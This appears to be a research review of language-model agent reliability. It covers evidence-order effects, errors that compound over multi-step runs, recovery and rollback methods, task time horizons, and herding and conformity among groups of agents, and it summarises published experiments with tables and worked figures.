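Combining a model's answers from different evidence orders has improved accuracy modestly. When Song and colleagues took the most common answer across eight orders, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for GPT-6.1-sol and 5.6 points for the least stable of the six language models. Even when a model chose the same answer in all eight orders, it was wrong 18 to 22% of the time. Paruchuri and colleagues tried two orders and kept an answer only when it was the same in both. This raised accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8% but left 20% of the cases without an answer.

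### Averaging more orders or separating the options

Testing every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows beyond two, since ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. Liu and colleagues used the same small decision model to compare remedies that require fewer tokens. Token use is per question, relative to asking once.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap to worst case, in points | Cost |
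|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Correcting for the average preference for each position | 67.9% | 12.5 | About 1 |
| Averaging eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | About 8 |
| Scoring options singly, then rotating a shortlist | 68.5% | 0 | 14 to 32 |
| Processing each option separately from the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Tree attention | 67.9% | 0 | 1 |

Correcting for an average position preference failed, probably because the effect of position varied from question to question. Processing each option without the question removed the order effect but also removed context the model needed. On questions such as "which of these is NOT …", this method's accuracy was 44%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

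Tree attention changes the attention mask so that each option can draw on the question but not on the other options. All options receive the same position numbers, and the model compares the options only at the end, so their order can't affect the result. This is the best remedy in the comparison, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the tests covered only models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters choosing from supplied options.

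Judges can also score long answers one at a time. Comparing ten answers in pairs takes 45 calls, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while scoring them separately takes ten. But the judge then can't compare answers directly, which it may need to do to tell two close answers apart.

### When the pipeline sets the order

In a pipeline, search tools and other programs often set the order of the evidence in the next prompt without anyone choosing it. Suppose an agent handling an insurance claim requests the police report, repair estimate and policy terms at the same time, and adds each one to the prompt as it arrives. A slow server can then change the order and possibly the decision. If a search tool mistakenly ranks an irrelevant document first, that position may give the document more influence over the answer.

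Paruchuri and colleagues found no reliable effect from reordering the descriptions of an agent's tools when the request made clear which tool was needed.

But small order effects can add up over several steps. Liu and colleagues tested decision models on web tasks and counted a task as a worst-case success only if the model succeeded in every order tested. For the most robust model, worst-case success was 88.8% of average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. This is close to the 55.2% (0.888⁵) that the serial reliability formula predicts if each step independently loses the same proportion.

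A developer could always sort the documents the same way, for example alphabetically. That would make the pipeline more repeatable, but the answer could still depend on an arbitrary order. Shuffling the documents during testing would reveal this dependence, but repeating the same run no longer would, because the order would not change.

Sometimes the order of events is evidence. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) gives the example of a port that restricts ship movements as a storm strengthens. Whether the restriction was justified depends on whether the warnings came before it. If each report is dated, a pipeline can rearrange the reports in the prompt to test whether their order changes the answer, without losing the order of events.

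## An agent that builds on its own earlier steps

Before each step, an agent reads its context, which soon consists largely of its own earlier plans, notes, and tool calls with their results. The agent can therefore treat an early mistake as evidence in every later step. In the insurance example, a single agent that misreads the repair estimate and writes the wrong figure in its notes may compare that figure with the car's value ten steps later without reopening the estimate.

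### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

The theory of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays near the middle of the road. It makes few mistakes there, but one mistake can take the car to the edge, where another is more likely because the recordings never show the car in that position.

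Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much this can cost. Let ε be the probability that the program departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert encounters, and let each step cost at most 1. Over *T* steps, the expected total cost *J* satisfies

*J*(program) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

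One factor of *T* appears because the first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps, with a probability of about ε at each. The other appears because that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps.

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of starting an error, and every step after an error is also wrong. A 10-step run then has 0.53 wrong steps on average, and a 20-step run has 1.97, nearly four times as many. If each step had a 1% chance of being wrong regardless of earlier mistakes, doubling the length would only double the average, from 0.1 to 0.2.

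The limit describes the worst case. Some problems reach this rate of growth, but in many others a program can recover from its mistakes.

### Training on the program's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns from the recordings.
2. The program performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the program reached with the right action.
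4. The program learns from all the data so far, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The driving program now gets lessons in steering back from the edge. Its limit becomes

*J*(program) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average error rate that any program of the chosen type can achieve on the situations collected in training. The new term, *u*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards.

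In the proof, the expert first controls the entire run, and the program then takes over one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most *u* times the chance of a wrong action at that step. Adding up all *T* steps gives an upper bound of *uT*ε.

This guarantee requires enough data and a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. It also assumes a mathematically convenient measure of error, which large neural networks generally don't provide. Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the limit grows in proportion to *T*. But a permanent mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can make *u* as large as *T*, which returns the limit to order *T*²ε.

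Language models have a similar mismatch because they learn to continue text written by people but then have to continue their own. Sinha and colleagues note that Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, as DAgger does, but uses rewards instead of an expert's labels.

### Earlier wrong answers cause new ones

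In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described how a language model's hallucinations, or false statements, can snowball. Sinha and colleagues later used their running-total task to test whether a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave models a list that assigned a number to each word, then gave them one word per turn to add to the total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best of the seven models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

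Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length alone was no longer much of a problem, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Because the researchers set the error rates themselves, this is strong evidence that past mistakes cause new ones. This may happen because models learn to continue the pattern in their context,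 even when it includes mistakes.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers, and the original numbers were still in the context. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

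Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while large models answering without reasoning could not add more than six.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Reasoning did not help in a test where models started with incomplete information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once.

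The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on that answer after they learned more. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Their responses were a third longer, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions.

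Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the user's information on four of the six tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One at a time, repeating earlier pieces each turn | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One at a time, repeating everything at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

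In the last row, the final message contained everything the model needed, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list at the start. The earlier conversation evidently made the answer worse, though its length may have contributed along with the model's wrong guesses.

These models are now old, and training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small open models to wait for missing information and then answer as they would have if given the complete instruction at the start. It concludes that this kind of failure can be largely eliminated. Like DAgger, it trained models on situations they encounter in use.

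### How a tool result can hide a mistake

A tool's confirmation can make an agent's mistake look like an established fact. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in plans, such as by choosing a meal or venue for each slot in a week. When an agent enters a value, a tool confirms only that it saved the value, not that the value is right. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those 1,074 runs, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved.

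Pakhomov and colleagues then paused 319 runs after such a mistake. They changed the record of what had happened but left the wrong value in the plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They measured how many of the next two or three slots that still needed the right value got it.

| Change to the record | Slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A note with no useful information | 51% |
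| A note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 66% |
| The mistake rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two changes both revealed the correct value, but the rewritten record also made it look as if nothing needed fixing. This probably explains much of the difference, although the note also differed in coming from the user and appearing later in the context.

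A second experiment, in a simulated set of everyday apps, varied both the tool's message and the state of the database. When a change had not taken effect, task success was 28% after a false success message and 45% after an accurate failure message. When the change had taken effect, the success message raised task success from 38% to 49%. The researchers created the mismatches between message and database. In the original runs, all 72 changes reported as successful had taken effect, so the results don't show how often false messages occur in ordinary use.

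A wrong plan can have a similar effect without any false message. If the insurance agent decides too early that the car is a write-off, it may look up only the car's market value and never request a second repair estimate. Every result it receives can then be accurate, but the evidence that would expose the mistake never enters its context.

### How often agents recover

Recent agents often fail after their first mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs of agents fixing software, operating a computer terminal or analysing biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

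A step was also 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Errors also cluster in runs where the task is too hard, so this ratio doesn't measure how much one error raises the chance of the next. Suppose 95% of runs have a constant 1% error rate per step and the other 5% have a constant 50% rate. Across all runs, a step would be about 16 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step, even though no error caused another. Sinha and colleagues' experiment shows that errors can cause later errors, but it is still unclear how large this effect is in ordinary agent work.

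Recovery depended on the task and the feedback available. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but still recovered, because program errors and other feedback exposed the mistakes. Terminal agents were more likely to notice a mistake but had less feedback to help them fix it.

Recovering from one error may also help an agent recover from the next. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from an error once went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of other errors. The record of a mistake and its repair may therefore be useful, although errors that happen repeatedly may simply be easier to fix.

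### Clearing the context and checking again

The simplest way to stop an agent from relying on old mistakes is to remove them from its context. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running-total task, models stayed accurate for longer. This works when the recent turns contain everything the next step needs, which is true of few practical tasks.

Summarising keeps more information, but a summary can turn a guess into a statement of fact or leave out a user's restrictions. In Pakhomov and colleagues' tests, the most useful record kept the mistake and explained what still needed fixing. They also describe an experiment by Gumaan on very small models. The agent was most likely to repeat a failed tool call when the call was deleted before the next attempt, along with the evidence that it didn't work.

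The agent can instead recheck the original source or the current state of its environment. This can help when its information is out of date, but *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) found that refreshing it made some tasks succeed and others fail. A method for choosing when to refresh raised success by 3 percentage points.

Asking the model to check its own work was less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, one family improved at first, but the extra text made it run out of context sooner. The reasoning models barely improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. An external test, such as running a program on examples with known answers, gives evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's earlier conclusions, though it can miss errors the examples don't cover.

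### Returning to a saved state

Restarting from an earlier point can undo both a bad record and its effects. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context and working environment together, so the agent can return to an earlier state while keeping information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates in the paper's tests. It can't undo a sent email or a payment, because the saved state covers only the environment the system controls.

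The agent also has to return to a point before its first mistake, or it will keep that mistake. Rahman and colleagues asked six recent models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best result was 26.8% for software tasks and 32.3% for terminal tasks.

The best correction to a failed run can depend on which model continues from it. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) replaced one action in a failed run and repeatedly ran the rest of the task. In simulated household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rose by about 71 percentage points over a random choice of correction when the correction was chosen by testing with that same model. Testing with a larger model from the same family instead reduced the gain by about 25 points. The larger model could recover from situations where the smaller one still needed help.

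Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. An agent that misunderstands the task may misunderstand it in the same way after a fresh start. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a model of coding agents in which treating retries as independent overestimates the chance of at least one success in three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

### Do long tasks have to fail exponentially?

In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues attribute to him the assumptions behind the serial reliability formula. Those assumptions imply that success must fall exponentially with length, but this does not follow if an agent can correct itself.

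*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple model in which an agent can make an error, recover from it or fail permanently. Suppose an agent on the right track has a 5% chance per step of going wrong, and an agent on the wrong track has a 45% chance per step of getting back. If every error remains recoverable, the agent's chance of being on track soon settles at 90%, whether the task has 20 steps or 20,000.

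If each step on the wrong track also has a 1% chance of making the error permanent, the probability of success eventually falls exponentially again, but it stays above one half for about 600 steps. Without recovery, it falls below one half at step 14. Recovery can therefore matter far more than a small reduction in the original error rate, and permanent mistakes determine whether very long tasks remain possible.

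Measured success rates don't follow one simple curve. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths and found average success rates of 76.3%, 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1%, from shortest to longest. These averages fell more slowly than the serial formula predicts. Tasks in the third group were about four times as long as those in the first, so the formula predicts a success rate of roughly 34% (0.763⁴), but the observed rate was 50.5%. Success also stopped falling in the longest group. The paper nevertheless concludes that success falls faster than the formula predicts, which was true for some models.

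Agents fail some long tasks because they lack a necessary skill, not because small mistakes accumulate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only 1.6% of tasks and fail all six times on another 1.6%.

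Agents can also complete much longer tasks than before. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it expects an agent to complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement, which often have no quick external test to reveal a mistake.

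These gains show that agents aren't limited to tasks of a fixed length, but any one agent's chance of success may still decline exponentially as tasks get longer. If the failure rate is constant during a task, moving from a five-hour horizon to a 12-hour one means that the hourly failure rate has fallen by 58%, so the decline is slower but still exponential.

Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increased as human working time went from two minutes to 30 minutes, but rose steadily beyond that. An agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

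An agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is a poor guide to how long a task it can safely handle when the work must almost always succeed. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, and one gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the other's.

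## Herding among language-model agents

When several agents work on the same problem, each may see the others' answers before giving its own. Those answers can be useful evidence, but they can also lead to herding, in which an agent follows the others despite its own evidence and one mistake spreads through the group. Experiments have produced mixed results on how readily language models herd. The models herded more than people did in a simulated music market, but hardly at all in a simulated stock market, even when herding would have been profitable.

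### A music market of language models

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model's training data could include their popularity, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a profile with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent saw all 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

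For each model, the researchers ran 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others, which gave the independent baseline. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had already received in their world. In eight of these worlds, every agent saw the titles in a new random order, and in the other eight, the most recommended songs came first.

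The counts changed the results for all 13 models. To measure by how much, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of the recommendations in a world with counts, and *q*ᵢ is its share in the independent world. *D* is zero when all the shares match. If two songs have equal shares in the independent world and one gets 90% in the world with counts, *D* is 0.37. With ordered lists, the average *D* across the 13 models was 1.19, about four times the figure for the human data. With random order, it was about nine times the human figure.

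Success also depended heavily on chance. With ordered lists, a song's share differed between two worlds of the same model by an average of 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's share of 2.1%. The difference between random halves of the independent group was only 0.3 points.

The next table uses correlations to compare two predictors of a song's popularity: its share among the first 30 agents (about 4% of each world) and its share in the independent world.

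| Population | First 30, random order | First 30, ordered list | Independent share, random order | Independent share, ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
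| Average of eight other models | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Herding only partly explains the high correlations with the first 30 agents. Even without counts, the models concentrated their choices on a few songs much more than people did, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.19, so later agents would tend to repeat the first 30 choices anyway. The gap between the two predictors is better evidence of herding. For GPT-5 it was small, and with random order the independent share was the better predictor. For Gemma 3 4B with ordered lists, the first 30 agents determined almost the entire outcome, and the appeal of the songs hardly mattered.

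Unlike the later choices in the human data, the models' later choices did not reliably drift back towards the independent ranking. With ordered lists, the average change between the first and second half of a run was close to zero, and individual worlds moved in either direction. Correction might still occur in longer runs.

Part of the herding came from the limit on how many songs each agent could read. With a limit of 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

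Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data only as a rough benchmark. People listened to different songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded the ones they liked. In one of the two human experiments, they saw a grid instead of a list. People also strongly favoured the top of a list even when its order was random, while most of the models barely did. Some of the apparent human herding with ordered lists was therefore probably position bias, so the models may respond to popularity itself even more strongly, relative to people, than the figures suggest. Listing the least popular songs first would test this.

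It is also unclear whether the agents were making mistakes. The songs had no correct ranking, and the agents were deciding what to recommend to others. A high count is reasonable evidence of what others like, at least until most of it comes from agents that were themselves following the count.

### Traders that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four models a trading task that Cipriani and Guarino had given to 32 financial professionals in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees all earlier trades. Before learning their signal, traders state what they would do if it were good and if it were bad, which shows whether the signal affects their decision. If a trader would buy with either signal, or sell with either, the trade is part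 of an information cascade.

The price can remove the reason to herd. After two purchases, the probability that the asset is worth 100 is 84.5%, the same as in the adoption example with 70% signals, where the third person adopted even with a bad signal. A bad signal lowers the third trader's expected value for the asset to 70, so she should sell if the price has already risen to 84.5. When the price takes full account of earlier trades, traders should always follow their own signals.

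Hansen and Lee also tested a price that moved too little and a price that stayed at 50. In both cases, following the crowd is sometimes the best choice.

| Price | Models following their own signal | Professionals following theirs | Models' cascade trades | Professionals' cascade trades | Decisions in which models should have followed the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully | 61% | 46% | 9% | 19% | 0% |
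| Adjusts too little | 97% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 37% |
| Fixed at 50 | Over 99% | Not tested | 0% | Not tested | 38% |

Hansen and Lee call decisions that follow the private signal "rational", and by that standard the models did better than the professionals. But the models never herded in these tests, and the last column shows that they often followed their signals when following the crowd would have earned them more.

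The models' explanations suggest why. In nearly two-thirds of cases, the models ignored what the earlier trades revealed and valued the asset using only their own signal, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. This also accounts for the 9% of cascade trades, all of which went against the crowd. In one run, after a series of sales had lowered the price to 15.52, two agents said they would buy even with a bad signal, and one explained that the asset was worth 30. The explanations predict the trades well here, though they may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

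The models followed the crowd more often, though still not always, when the researchers told them each time that it was the best choice. With the price that adjusted too little, they herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was the best choice in 82%. Their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

The models' attention to their signals also depended on presentation. In the main tests, a white signal was good and a blue one was bad. When red was good and green was bad instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time.

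### Why the two experiments might disagree

Prices can't be the whole explanation, because the models ignored the crowd even when the price was fixed. The two experiments also differed in other ways. Each trader had a signal with a stated accuracy, so it could easily calculate an answer without considering anyone else. An agent in the music market had only lyrics to judge, and the recommendation count was the one number it saw. The counts also summarised the crowd's opinion, whereas a trader had to work out what a list of trades implied. The asset had a true value, unlike the songs. The experiments also had no models in common.

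In a third experiment, described in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave nine models a piece of private evidence and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how accurate the evidence and each adviser were. The models chose between two diagnoses, two verdicts or two types of investment, and said how confident they were.

These models did use other people's choices. Across all three tasks, they became more confident as the combined evidence grew stronger, and they almost always chose the more likely option. Telling a model how accurate its own signal is therefore isn't enough to make it ignore everyone else. A more important difference may be that Zhong and colleagues also stated the advisers' accuracy, while Hansen and Lee's traders had to infer what each trade revealed.

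Zhong and colleagues used the models' confidence to estimate how much weight the models gave each source. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1. In the legal task, the models gave private evidence a weight of 0.81 and advisers a weight of about 1.55. These weights are easier to interpret when converted to accuracies. Multiplying the log-odds of a source's stated accuracy by its weight gives the log-odds of the accuracy that the model in effect assumed.

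| Task | Stated accuracy of every source | Accuracy assumed for own evidence | Accuracy assumed for each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 67% | 65% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that great uncertainty makes models rely too much on the crowd, as social pressure makes people do. The evidence for this is weak. Treating a 55% adviser as a 58% adviser is a small error, and a preference for round confidence figures might produce it. Each level of accuracy also appeared in only one task, so something about legal cases could explain the error. The models gave human and AI advisers the same weight.

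Small errors of this kind can still matter in a sequence. With the legal weights, one earlier choice outweighs an agent's own evidence, so every later agent would copy the first. The chance of a wrong cascade would be 45%, compared with 40% for perfect reasoners who follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced.

To separate the explanations, researchers could give the same models a question with a known answer and vary three things independently. An agent's own evidence could be a stated probability or a document it must judge. Earlier choices could appear as a plain list or as options ranked by popularity. The reward could be fixed or could fall as an option becomes popular, as it does when demand raises a price. This gives eight conditions, each with its own independent baseline.

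If stated probabilities protect models from herding, models should resist herding even when the options are ranked. If ranking causes herding, models should herd on ranked options whatever form the evidence takes. If the models hardly herd in any of the eight conditions, the most likely explanation for herding in the music market would be that choices there have no correct answer.

### Majorities that keep themselves going

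In the music market, each agent acted once. In many systems agents can reconsider, which might let them undo a bad start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy and support for fossil fuels. Each agent in a group of 50 held one of the two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw all the others' opinions and stated which of the two it supported. It had no memory of its own earlier opinion.

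One formula described nearly all the results. Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own leaning towards the first opinion.

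Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided usually ends up favouring it. But if everyone starts with the second opinion, an agent that reconsiders has only a 4% chance of switching. The group settles with about 94% of agents holding the second opinion, even though the model favours the first.

A majority of this kind can last when β is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than

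*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is 0.27. With a leaning of 0.3, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 77% of the time, and the group eventually returns to that opinion from any starting point. A modest difference between individual agents can therefore decide whether a group recovers from a bad start.

The share of opinion pairs below the limit was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In simulations that started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

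A temporary disturbance can have a permanent effect for the same reason. On a question about classifying gender, the researchers took a group of 50 Gemma agents, added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and then removed those 35. The original 50 kept their new opinion. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 such agents changed the group's opinion only while those agents were present.

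De Marzo and colleagues call an outcome "misaligned" when it goes against the model's own leaning. They did not score the opinions as right or wrong. The agents' only information was the other agents' opinions, which probably makes conformity stronger than it would be if they also had evidence to examine.

### Group size

A large group is more accurate than a small one if its members vote independently, are usually right, and make unrelated errors. If the members influence one another, a larger group is more predictable but not necessarily more accurate.

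*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five rounds, and the game continues until nearly all of them use the same word. Neither word is correct, and following others is sensible because the goal is to match.

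To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every possible history. They then sampled from those probabilities instead of running the model each time. In smaller groups, this gave results close to those from running the models.

When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for groups of 10, 98% for groups of 100 and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. GPT-4o had almost no preference between these words at the start of the game, so testing single agents would not have revealed the result. A group can also reverse its members' preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

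One random choice can set the direction for a group of three, but in a group of 1,000, random choices largely cancel out, leaving the model's typical response to the histories it encounters. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with five agents may therefore show little about how a system with 500 will behave.

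In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the models' own leanings tended to weaken. A bad majority may therefore be at least as hard to reverse in a larger group.

### Reviewers who exist only in the prompt

In all these experiments, following others was either reasonable or impossible to score as an error. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) used a task with a definite answer, in which a model had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a log. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, described as a preliminary guess.

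Depending on the run, the prompt mentioned no reviewers, one reviewer who expressed no opinion, or two, three or five reviewers who had all agreed on the wrong identifier. The reviewers were only names, such as Claude or GPT, and no other model took part. The irrelevant background text came from three collections of test questions. The table shows how often the models found the right identifier.

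| Model and background text | No reviewers | One, no opinion | Two agree | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software problems | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, general research tasks | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, general research tasks | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, general research tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

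The wrong identifier was in every prompt, but without reviewers, no model adopted it more than 2% of the time. With two reviewers and the software texts, GPT-5.4 adopted it 74% of the time, although its written reasoning often cited much of the evidence for the right answer. This is strong evidence that the claim of agreement caused the errors, rather than the identifier's presence in the prompt.

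Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4's independent reasoning collapses at two reviewers, but their design can't separate the effect of the number of reviewers from the effect of claimed agreement. The single reviewer never endorsed the wrong answer, while groups of two or more always did. A single reviewer who endorsed it might have done just as much harm, and accuracy rose slightly as the number of reviewers increased beyond two.

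In one set of runs with conversations as the background text, even a reviewer without an opinion cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model seldom adopted the wrong identifier, and usually gave neither the right one nor the wrong one.

The order of the names also seemed to matter. According to the paper's abstract, swapping two reviewers raised accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points, from 37% to 61%. With 100 runs in each order, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries. However, this was the largest difference among 18 such swaps, six for each model, and allowing for all 18 raises the probability to about 1%. Some effect of order is therefore likely, but 24 points probably overstates its usual size.

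The examples in the main text are smaller. On the software texts, GPT-5.4 was right 21% of the time when the prompt named Claude before GPT and 31% when it named GPT first. On its own, a 10-point difference between two sets of 100 runs could easily be chance, although a test that paired the runs by text might be more sensitive. With one Claude and two GPT reviewers, moving Claude from first to second place raised accuracy from 22% to 40%. Shehata and Li recommend naming the most authoritative reviewer last.

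The advice to mix reviewers from different companies has less support. On the software texts, GPT-5.4 did worse with five GPT reviewers (29%) than with five Claude reviewers (47%). On the general research tasks, it did better with the GPT reviewers (62%) than with the Claude reviewers (43%).

### The advantage of speaking first

When agents in a debate speak in turn, all the others see the first agent's answer before giving their own. The first agent's influence can therefore exceed its share of the votes, even if it is no more accurate than the rest.

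Suppose five agents would each be right 70% of the time on their own, with independent errors. If each gives its own answer, the majority is right 84% of the time. Suppose instead that each of the last four has a 50% chance of copying the first agent's answer and otherwise gives its own. The majority is then almost always right when the first agent is right, but only 13% of the time when the first agent is wrong. Overall, the majority is right 73% of the time, so copying half the time removes most of the benefit of using five agents instead of one.

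Hashemi and colleagues describe an experiment by Mingze Zhong and colleagues in which 100 agents rated a film one after another while seeing the average of the earlier ratings. Later ratings stayed close to that average. This shows that early answers influenced later ones on a question of taste, which has no correct answer.

Rotating the speaking order would measure the advantage of speaking first in a real debate. If the final answer agrees with an agent's initial answer more often when that agent speaks first, the order has an effect. The comparison requires each agent's answer from before the debate, because an accurate agent will often agree with the final answer whatever its position in the order.

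### Do more capable models herd less?

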